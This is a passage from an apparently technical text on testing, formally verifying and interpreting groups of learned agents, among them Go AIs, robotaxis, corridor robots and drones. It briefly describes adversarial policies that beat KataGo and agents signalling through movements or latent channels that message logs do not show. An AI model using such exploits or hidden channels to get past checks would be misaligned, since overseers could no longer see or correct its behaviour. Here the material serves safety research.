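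Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

A tester who had recorded thousands of KataGo's games against strong players would have reported an excellent score, and the $3/n$ bound would have been correct for similar opponents. The bound would not have applied to an opponent who steered the game into positions that such players never reach.

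It is unclear how much this matters on a street, since pedestrians aren't trying to make a car crash. Such an attack shows that a failure exists, but not how often people would run into it. Still, people may learn to exploit a cautious car, and a competitor's policy trained in traffic might find such weaknesses by trial and error. The Go programs also shared the weakness, which suggests that buying software from different suppliers might spread the risk less than one would hope.

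Adversarial testing is harder when the task is cooperative, because an adversarial partner can make success impossible for any agent. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that in the cooking game, such a partner could stand in front of the delivery counter and prevent any score. Similarly, a person lying across a corridor would block any robot. Limiting the adversary to plausible behaviour, as adaptive stress testing does, avoids this problem, but the result then depends again on the human model.

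### Unit tests for a kitchen

Knott and colleagues tried testing their cooking agents with real people, but players varied so much that a useful signal would have required huge samples. They instead borrowed *unit tests* from software engineering, each a small check of one situation with a known right answer.

They listed situations that might cause trouble, turned each into a concrete scene, and then watched and played with trained agents to find more. The tests fall into three groups:

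- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on delivering the soup in its hands while the agent is in the way, and the agent should move.
- **Unusual partners that the agent can recognise only from memory.** The partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's tasks.

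Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter. The researchers ran the tests 50 times and recorded the share of successes. For comparison, they measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it hadn't trained with.

None of the learned agents scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-written planner outscored them in each group of tests, with 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests. The planner has almost no memory, though, so passing the memory tests evidently doesn't always require it.

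The tests and the average reward often gave different results. Agents that started training from moments in recorded human games did better on the tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the reward would have dropped a change that made the agents more robust. Training with a mixture of cloned and hand-written partners raised the reward but left the test scores about the same. Knott and colleagues suspect this is because the 20 partners used to measure the reward were the same kind of mixture.

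Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, since the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Knott and colleagues also discarded scenes in which the right answer was ambiguous, such as when the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner prefers. In those scenes, a convention decides whether the pair succeeds. They suggest accepting any of several reasonable actions in such cases, but this wouldn't catch a robot that keeps left in a hospital where everyone keeps right, because either side is reasonable in itself.

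### What testing can measure

Testing works much better for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are far more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. At those rates, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had an estimated 1,020. With 180 crashes, the statistical error on Waymo's rate is about 15%, which is too small to explain the gap.

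An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, also found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The IIHS could study only Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its president said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

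Counting crashes of every severity needs even less driving. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) estimates that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars for a year. Bishop argues that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone. This assumes that driverless cars crash in much the same way as people do, and a learned policy may not. In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulations, a far larger share of at-fault collisions was severe with plain self-play than with the anchor, so two policies with equal crash counts could injure very different numbers of people.

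Staged releases also let developers gather evidence while few people are exposed. Suppose a new release causes ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers, or one every 27,000 miles. If the operator first installs it on 100 cars that each drive 140 miles a day, roughly Waymo's average, those cars will have an injury crash about every two days, and the operator can withdraw the release within a week. In a fleet of 4,000, the same release would cause about 21 injury crashes a day. To show that a release is no worse than human drivers, the 100 cars would need to drive for about two months without an injury crash.

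A small trial can't reveal problems that depend on the size of the fleet, such as standoffs between cars running the same software or the overload of remote assistants in San Francisco. An operator can enlarge the fleet in steps and count these events at each step, including meetings between two of its own cars that end with both standing still. If 1,000 meetings pass without a standoff, the true rate is probably below three in 1,000. With 4,000 cars on the road, a rate that low could still produce several standoffs a day.

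## Can the joint behaviour be proved safe?

A test covers only the runs that somebody made. *Formal verification* aims to cover every possible run at once, with a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, set out the problem for a group of learned agents. The verifier starts with:

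- the trained network of every agent, with its weights fixed;
- what each agent observes in each state;
- a model of the surroundings, made up of a set $X_0$ of starting states and a rule $\tau$ that lists every state that may follow a given state and joint action;
- the property to prove.

If the property is "no two bodies come closer than one metre" and $p_i(x)$ is the position of body $i$ in state $x$, counting robots and people alike, the task is to show that

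$$\lVert p_i(x) - p_j(x)\rVert \ge 1 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j \text{ and every state } x \text{ reachable from } X_0.$$

Unlike the $P$ of the Markov game, the rule $\tau$ contains no probabilities. Turning back, even if a walker does it only once in a million passes, counts as much as walking straight on. Nobody has to estimate how common each behaviour is, but the proof covers only behaviour that $\tau$ includes.

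### From a network to inequalities

Many networks are built from *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Suppose two such neurons set the corridor robot's speed $v$, in metres per second, from its distance $d$ to the nearest person, in metres:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.8).$$

The robot must never exceed 0.8 metres per second, the limit worked out earlier for blind corners. Each neuron is either on or off, and once that is settled the formula is a straight line:

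| First neuron | Second neuron | Distances | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.8 or more | $d - (d - 0.8) = 0.8$ |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.8 | $d$ |
| Off | Off | 0 or less | 0 |
| Off | On | None ($d$ can't be both below 0 and above 0.8) | – |

No case contains a speed above 0.8, so the limit holds for every distance, including those nobody tested. Training rarely produces such round weights, though. If the second neuron's weight is 0.9 instead of 1, the robot drives at 0.82 one metre from a person, which a tester might dismiss as a rounding error, and at 1.22 five metres away. A solver would return, as a counterexample, a distance at which the robot exceeds the limit.

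Solvers don't work from a table. They replace each neuron $y = \max(0, x)$ with four inequalities and a switch $b$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le x + M(1 - b), \qquad y \le M b.$$

$M$ is a number larger than $|x|$ can ever be. Setting $b = 1$ forces $y = x$, and $b = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Verification is then a search for switch settings and inputs that break the property. If none exist, the property is proved.

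### How hard is one network?

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of on/off settings. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network had up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Their program searches for a solution to the constraints without fixing the settings, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it gets stuck. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the others often turned out to have only one possible setting.

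The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Engineers had compressed its advisory table from more than 2 gigabytes into networks of less than 3 megabytes. They could no longer inspect a finite list of advisories, but proof can make up for part of that loss. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. The proofs took about 3.5 hours for one kind and 8 for the other. Proving a property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Solvers have become much faster since 2017.

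One property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property had been too strict. The program also used rounded arithmetic, which left a small chance that a proof was wrong. Every property concerned one network's advice at one moment, so none covered whether two aircraft that both follow such advice stay apart.

Katz and colleagues also showed that checking a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Anyone can confirm a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their argument turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of statements such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$" all true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron handles each statement:

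$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

Each statement's result is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The results add up to the number of statements only if every statement is true. A method that could check any network quickly could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

This doesn't mean that checking a network needs exponential time. Many computer scientists had assumed that 3-SAT does (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), but two papers refuted this in October 2026. The refutation doesn't give verifiers a faster tool. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The speed-up also doesn't automatically extend to other problems. According to *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter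 Time* (2026), it extends through translations into 3-SAT that keep the formula small, but Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into networks, which is the opposite direction.

According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If it is true, some networks are still almost exponentially hard to check, because the translation needs only one neuron per statement and two per variable. Trained networks can be much easier to check than these worst cases.

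### Several agents, many steps and memory

The number of switches to check grows with the number of robots and time steps. Two robots that each use the two-neuron network have four switches in total at each step, so ten steps involve 40 switches, which have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations.

The number of states grows in a similar way. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses a game in which robots collect flags while avoiding cameras. The game has about 15,000 states with one robot and 820 million with three. To avoid checking every state, the researchers checked a coarser model, in which a robot chooses which room to enter instead of each move, and then blocked any action that departed from the checked plan.

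Memory adds another difficulty. A robot that saw a man walk round the corner should remember him, and *recurrent* networks do this by feeding some of their own numbers, the *hidden state*, back in at the next step. A verifier has to allow for every hidden state that could arise. The quick method tracks only the highest and lowest value of each number, which can be far too pessimistic. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory $z$ that starts at 0:

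$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big).$$

The first inner term can be as high as 1 and the second as low as 0, so the quick method allows $z$ to grow by 1 at every step. In fact the second term is never smaller than the first, so $z$ stays at 0. The inequalities with switches capture this, but they take longer to solve. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use the quick method to settle as many switches as it can and solve exactly for the rest.

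A program can in principle always determine whether the joint behaviour is safe over a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly, but proofs are still possible in particular cases. The usual method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. For a robot driving towards a wall, this could be the set of states from which it can still brake in time, provided its policy always brakes before leaving that set. Barrier functions, which some safety layers use, describe such sets with a formula.

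### Checking a policy and finding the best one

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) considered agents that each see only part of the situation. They showed that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given score within a limited number of steps is *NEXP-complete*, even for two agents. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This result is about finding a good joint policy, though it is easily mistaken for one about verification.

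Verification is easier because the joint policy already exists. In a small gridworld with policies that use no memory, a program can start from each initial state, follow every transition that $\tau$ allows, and stop when it finds no new states. The work is proportional to the number of joint states and transitions, which may be enormous, but the program doesn't have to compare all the policies the agents could have had. Training avoids Bernstein and colleagues' problem by producing a policy that scores well but may not be the best.

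### What verifiers have proved so far

Exact proofs about several learned agents exist only for very small networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) instead estimated how often a policy fails. They sampled hidden states at random and trained a classifier to discard those that could never arise. Without the classifier, the estimated failure rate in their smallest navigation task was 24%, while the exact rate was 1.4%.

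| Work | Networks | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | One agent, two recurrent layers of 16 units | A cart keeps a pole balanced forever | Proved in about 10 seconds |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Two or four agents, two recurrent layers of 8 units each | The first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning; limits of up to 9 steps | Some claims proved, others refuted |
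| Marzari and Marchesini | Two agents, one recurrent layer of 16 units | Each agent pushes when it stands in front of a box | Fails in an estimated 1.18% of cases, ±1.76 points |
| Marzari and Marchesini | The same with 32 units and a larger grid | The same | Fails in an estimated 1.73% of cases, ±2.12 points |

In Hosseini and colleagues' multi-agent task, the agents had to avoid collisions, but neither property covers collisions. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, nine steps cover less than a second of movement. For a simulated Moon lander with 32 units per network layer, checking its tilt one step ahead took at most a tenth of a second, while checking ten steps ahead took 6.6 to 9.2 minutes.

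Marzari and Marchesini's estimates took less than 0.05 seconds each, while an exact method failed to finish within 45 minutes on a single agent with 12 units. But at 99% confidence, both margins of error are larger than the estimates, so the true failure rates could be close to zero or above 2.9% and 3.8% respectively. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a margin of $\varepsilon$. A margin of one in a million would take about 2.6 trillion usable samples, and the classifier would also have to be almost perfect.

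Their method also checks each agent separately and reports the worse result. That works for a requirement like "each agent pushes" but not for "the agents stay a metre apart", which depends on both agents at once. In Altmann and colleagues' doorway experiment, each agent would have passed such a check.

Policies for real traffic are much larger. Hosseini and colleagues' agents, with 8 units per layer, have roughly 300 to 400 weights each if the layers are plain. Chang and colleagues' driving policy has about 65,000, though it is small for its field and drives only simulated cars. The speed-limit controller in Tennessee runs on 67 signs at once, while the largest of these proofs covers four agents. A robotaxi's inputs also include camera images, and nobody can write inequalities that describe exactly the images where a child stands behind a parked van.

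### Proving each agent safe on a condition

Engineers can avoid much of this growth with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which replaces one proof about the whole group with a separate proof for each agent. Suppose two robots, A and B, approach each other in a corridor, and the maker wants each to stay in the half on its own right, at least half a metre from the centre line. They would then pass at least a metre apart. The maker proves that A stays in its half as long as B stays in its own, and then proves the same for B. A's proof allows B to move in any way within B's half, so it doesn't need to include B's network.

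This looks circular, since each guarantee depends on the other. Counting steps resolves it. Let $G_i$ be agent $i$'s guarantee. Every $G_i$ has to hold at the start, and each agent's proof has to show that

$$G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_n \text{ up to step } t \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; G_i \text{ at step } t + 1.$$

If all the guarantees hold up to step 0, they hold at step 1, then at step 2, and at every step after that. When all the robots run the same network under the same conditions, one proof covers any number of them.

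The argument doesn't carry over to guarantees of progress. The maker might prove that A moves once B has moved and that B moves once A has moved, but both statements are true of two robots that stand at a doorway forever. A group can therefore be proved never to collide and still deadlock.

Assume-guarantee reasoning suits machines that all come from one maker, because the maker can choose the guarantees, train the policies to keep them and repeat the proofs for each update. Several makers would need a published standard, like the one aircraft use for collision avoidance. People are harder to include because they guarantee nothing. The woman in the corridor hasn't agreed to stay in her half, and if she crosses the centre line, A's proof no longer applies. At Überlingen both computers followed the standard, but one crew did the opposite of what its computer advised.

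### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to extend such promises to human drivers is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It gives formulas for common-sense duties such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. By the same step-by-step argument, no car hits another if every car follows the rules. A car that follows them can still crash if other drivers break them, but it is never to blame.

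For a car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most. The first three terms are the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest one.

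The required gap depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the gap is 83 metres. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 instead of 4, the gap drops to 42 metres. Cautious assumptions reduce road capacity. Cars 83 metres apart would fill a lane with only about 1,200 vehicles an hour, while a busy freeway lane carries 2,000 or more. Human drivers would also keep moving into the gaps.

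The formula can also be wrong, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. For a car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, behind a truck at 20 metres per second that can't brake harder than 3, the formula gives a gap of 11 metres if the other numbers are unchanged. The car needs about 23 metres, because it is so much faster at first that with a smaller gap it would hit the truck while both are still moving. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, extended the formula to cover collisions during braking. They also pointed out that slopes and road surfaces change how well cars brake, sometimes during the manoeuvre itself, and that allowing for the worst case can make a car impractically cautious.

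Another objection is that a fleet could follow RSS perfectly and still cause more rear-end crashes than the cars it replaced. Some of the Tartu cars gave way on the main road to cars that should have waited for them. If such a car stops and a human driver runs into the back of it, the human is to blame under RSS for following too closely. At 67 mph, a driver who keeps the commonly recommended two-second gap is only 60 metres behind, which is too close under the cautious numbers above.

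### The people inside the proof

Any proof about machines among people depends on how $\tau$ models the people. If $\tau$ allows every movement a human body can make, "No two bodies closer than one metre" is false, because a person can walk up to a parked robot. The maker can instead try to prove that the robot always stops before anyone touches it. The 1.3 metres from the ISO 10218 example is enough only if people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 0.6 seconds the robot needs to react and stop, and so reaches it while it is still moving.

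Allowing for running children would raise the distance to about 2.2 metres, and in a busy corridor the robot would hardly ever move. Every assumption that lets it move more, such as "nobody runs" or "nobody turns back suddenly", means the proof doesn't cover some people. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated driving, lists which assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but doesn't set their values.

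A proof does make the remaining question easier to answer. Counting contacts between robots and people is slow because they are rare, and each one does harm, but cameras can record how fast people walk before any robot arrives. By the $3/n$ bound, 30,000 independent passes with nobody above 1.6 metres per second would show that fewer than one pass in 10,000 breaks the assumption. But the recordings must come from the same population that will meet the robot. If children visit the hospital mainly at weekends, 30,000 weekday passes are poor evidence of how often somebody will run.

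## Can people read how the agents coordinate?

Exact proofs about groups of learned agents cover only very small networks, and only properties that someone has specified. If people could read how the agents coordinate, they might notice a dangerous pattern before anyone had listed it as a hazard.

People may be unable to read each agent's network, the signals between agents, or the convention the group follows, such as keeping left. Networks are hard to read because, for example, no single weight in the corridor robot's policy means "slow down at corners". The signals may be radio messages or small differences in how the agents move. Researchers have methods for reading networks and testing signals, but these don't automatically reveal the convention.

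### Why reading each agent isn't enough

*ConventionPlay* (2026) makes the idea of a convention precise by treating each one as a set of policies. If $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the score when $\pi$ and $\pi'$ work together, two policies from the same set must satisfy

$$J(\pi, \pi') \ge \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \epsilon,$$

and two policies from different sets must satisfy

$$J(\pi, \pi') \le \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \delta,$$

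where $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$. In the corridor, "keep left" and "keep right" each score 1 with a copy and 0 with each other, so they belong to different conventions for any $\delta$ up to 1.

These formulas contain only the scores of pairs. Someone who completely understood one robot's network would know that it steers left when something approaches, but not whether that is safe. Even someone who had read every robot's network would still have to work out what happens when the robots meet, at every speed and angle. When a robot meets a person, only the robot's network can be read.

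Policies written as ordinary computer code show the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models (AI systems that write text and code) on coordination tasks, and some of them wrote a program to act as their policy. These programs scored well with copies of themselves but coordinated poorly with programs written independently, partly because some rules settled a choice by the order in which the options were listed. For example, if two robots have to meet, one program might pick the first charging point on the list and the other might pick the nearest one. Anybody can read both rules, but the robots can still go to different charging points.

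### Do the agents use their messages?

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to each reach a different goal on a 6-by-6 grid. The agents earn 1 point for succeeding, and lose 0.1 for choosing the same goal and 0.01 for each step. At every step, each agent sends the other a 0 or a 1. These signals have no assigned meaning, but the agents could learn to use 0 for "I'm taking the first goal" and 1 for "I'm taking the second".

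After training, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time when it had received a 0 and 4.5% when it had received a 1. The messages may not have caused this difference, because both agents could see the whole grid and the position of the goals may have influenced both the message and the move. When the researchers replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, a difference that would take about 11,000 test runs under each condition to distinguish from chance.

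Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two questions that such results mix up:

- *Positive signalling*: does the message depend on what the sender saw or is about to do?
- *Positive listening*: does the message change what the receiver does?

They trained pairs of agents on games with a single round. Both agents see a table of payoffs, which changes at random every round. They exchange messages and then act at the same moment. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated how much an agent's message $m$ reveals about its own next action $a$:

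$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This is 0 if the message reveals nothing. With two actions it can reach at most about 0.69.

| Set-up | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets random messages instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

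The agents signalled their intentions about as clearly when nobody could receive the messages. One network produced both the message and the action, so when it learned to group situations by the action they called for, the messages followed the same grouping by accident. To measure listening, the researchers changed the message and calculated the effect on the receiver's choice. The change made practically no difference in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight.

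Agents that have a communication channel and succeed at their task may be ignoring the channel and coordinating by convention. Lowe and colleagues accept an improvement after adding a channel as good evidence that agents use it. They put less trust in a drop in performance after removing the channel, because a network may fail when its messages suddenly become zeros even if they never carried anything useful. They recommend changing the message and measuring how the receiver responds.

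Later work has found agents that do act on the messages they receive. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for prey in which one agent is blind by design. When another agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, the blind agent turns round at the next step and heads for the prey. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced messages with random values or zeros.

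Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied similar tests to language models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. They replaced the message about a maths problem with one about a different problem. On one set of school maths questions, adding the channel lowered a small model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the right content recovered 5.2 of them. On a harder set, the channel raised accuracy by 15 points, and by 8.3 even when the message was about the wrong problem. The samples were small, with 100 questions in the first comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

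### Signals without a channel

Agents can also signal through their movements, which a log of their radio messages would not show. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained pursuers that had no communication channel to catch a faster target. The pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step through their positions (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question). The amount rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the target and had to cooperate more.

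*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes agents that learn to cooperate by exchanging messages in training and then perform about as well without them. Removing a communication channel therefore doesn't necessarily make coordination easier to follow. According to the review, learned messages are often hard to interpret, especially in the better-performing systems. One remedy is to reward agents in training for messages that resemble natural language.

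Designers can also have a program search for written rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) used simulations to find which sets of rules worked best for a group of language-model agents. One rule was to broadcast only after finding at least two resources. People can read this rule and know when the agents should communicate, but they still have to test whether the agents follow it.

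### Copying a network into a tree

The most developed way to make a network readable is *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model is usually a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for the corridor robot might test whether anyone is within two metres, then whether that person is on the left, and then set a speed.

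Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the situations it gets into. In later rounds, run the newest tree instead, because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided.
2. Record what the network would do in each situation.
3. Build a training set that favours situations where a mistake is costly. The weight of situation $s$ is $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the network's expected score minus the expected score after the worst possible action.
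4. Train a new tree on this set and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that scores best in test runs.

If the worst action beside a blind corner lowers the robot's expected score by 1.7, from 0.8 to −0.9, and the worst action in an empty corridor lowers it by only 0.01, the corner gets 170 times the weight.

Without these weights, a tree can agree with the network almost everywhere and still miss the reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a long route on which the network goes left until it reaches one turning. A tree that always goes left is wrong only at that turning but gets none of the reward, while a tree that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but reaches another exit with a reward nearly as large.

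For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes (its questions and final actions) that matched the network's perfect score. The tree received the ball's position as numbers instead of the picture on the screen. Checking how far those numbers could shift without changing the tree's action took under 3 seconds per situation. Reluplex, the 2017 program that checked the drone networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on a comparable network and failed to finish one case within an hour.

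The researchers also distilled a network for a simplified Pong, and the resulting tree of 31 nodes played 50 perfect games. A solver then found that the tree could lose if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers used the losing case to find where the tree was choosing badly and added one question at the top. Given the game's simplified physics and a minimum ball speed, the solver then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses, which nobody could prove for the original network.

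### Trees for a team

If engineers distil each agent's network into a decision tree separately, each tree learns to work with partners that still run their original networks. Once all the agents switch to trees, each has partners it didn't train with. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees together, one level at a time. While adding a level to one tree, the program predicts what the others will do and discards examples in which too many of them would choose the wrong action.

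In one of their tests, two defenders guard two targets, and an adversary doesn't know which one is real, so the defenders should cover both. When the researchers extracted the trees separately, both defenders based their decisions mostly on the real target, which could give it away. When they grew the trees together, each defender watched a different target, and the defenders succeeded 44 percentage points more often against a range of opponents. In this test, comparing the two defenders' trees side by side revealed part of the convention.

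In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extended the approach to agents that send messages. In their main experiment, five simulated drones have 200 steps to reach three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone can detect targets only within two cells, but it sends one of 128 message codes to any drone within eight cells.

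Trees that used the drones' raw observations chose the same action as the network in 78.2% of situations. The researchers then designed 50 inputs by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the codes received, and agreement rose to 97.9%. Each drone's tree was 15 questions deep and contained about 1,800 questions.

They then translated the trees into a probability model and checked 18 properties with PRISM, the program that also appeared in the delivery-vehicle safety case. To keep the model manageable, they checked collisions for two drones at a time and added up the probabilities. Statistics from 1,000 runs stood in for the other drones. The model met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five on safety:

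| Property | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | at most 1% |
| Deadlock | 0.8% | at most 2% |
| Leaving the area | 2.1% | at most 5% |
| Keeping the minimum distance | 97.2% | at least 95% |
| Staying within communication range | 94.3% | at least 90% |
| Reaching all targets in time | 43.8% | at least 50% |
| Dividing up roles | 68.8% | at least 75% |

These are calculations about a statistical model, and Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that they are guaranteed upper limits. Some details also need correcting. For seven drones, they estimate the collision probability at 0.41% and the worst-case error at 1.68 percentage points, and conclude that the total stays well below 1%, but the two figures add up to 2.09%. Another listed requirement is to capture at least three targets, which the model met with a probability of at least 70%. With only three targets in total, this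 should be the same event as capturing them all, which had a probability of 43.8%, so one of the formulas probably doesn't express what its name suggests.

The model also satisfied the property that a drone usually changes its action at some point after it receives a message. A drone moving around a grid will do that even if it ignores every message. To test whether a drone responds to messages, the researchers would have to change the message and see whether the drone acts differently.

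### What 98% agreement is worth

A proof about a tree covers the network only as long as the two agree. Suppose they agree on 98% of steps and the disagreements are independent. The chance that a run of 100 steps contains no disagreement is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

In the other 87% of runs, the network at some point acts differently from the tree, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

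Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case limit for the network's probability of failure:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement. For their drones this is $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$. No probability exceeds 1, so the limit rules nothing out, as they acknowledge. To keep it below 1%, the tree and the network could disagree on only about one step in 29,000.

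Real disagreements are not independent, and some are more dangerous than others. In the drone experiment, 68% happened when at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was close enough for a collision. The researchers also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, close to the model's 0.3%. But those runs show, without any tree, that the collision rate is below 1% in this simulator, so the evidence about the network comes mainly from testing.

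### Using the tree itself

Engineers can avoid this gap by installing the tree in the machine and discarding the network. The proof then describes the policy that actually runs. The price is whatever performance the tree loses. The table compares trees from three studies, the VIPER paper, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) and Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*:

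| Task | Tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner (Bastani and colleagues) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Higher |
| Simulated runner (*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*) | Size limit of 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 | Higher |
| Three agents covering three targets (Chen and colleagues) | 4 questions deep | 144.5 | 122.7 | Lower |
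| Two defenders against an adversary (Chen and colleagues) | 4 questions deep | 7.72 | 8.19 | Higher |
| Traffic lights, 3 junctions in Cologne (Chen and colleagues) | 4 questions deep | 16.7 | 18.9 | Lower |
| Traffic lights, 7 junctions in Ingolstadt (Chen and colleagues) | 4 questions deep | 19.8 | 23.0 | Lower |

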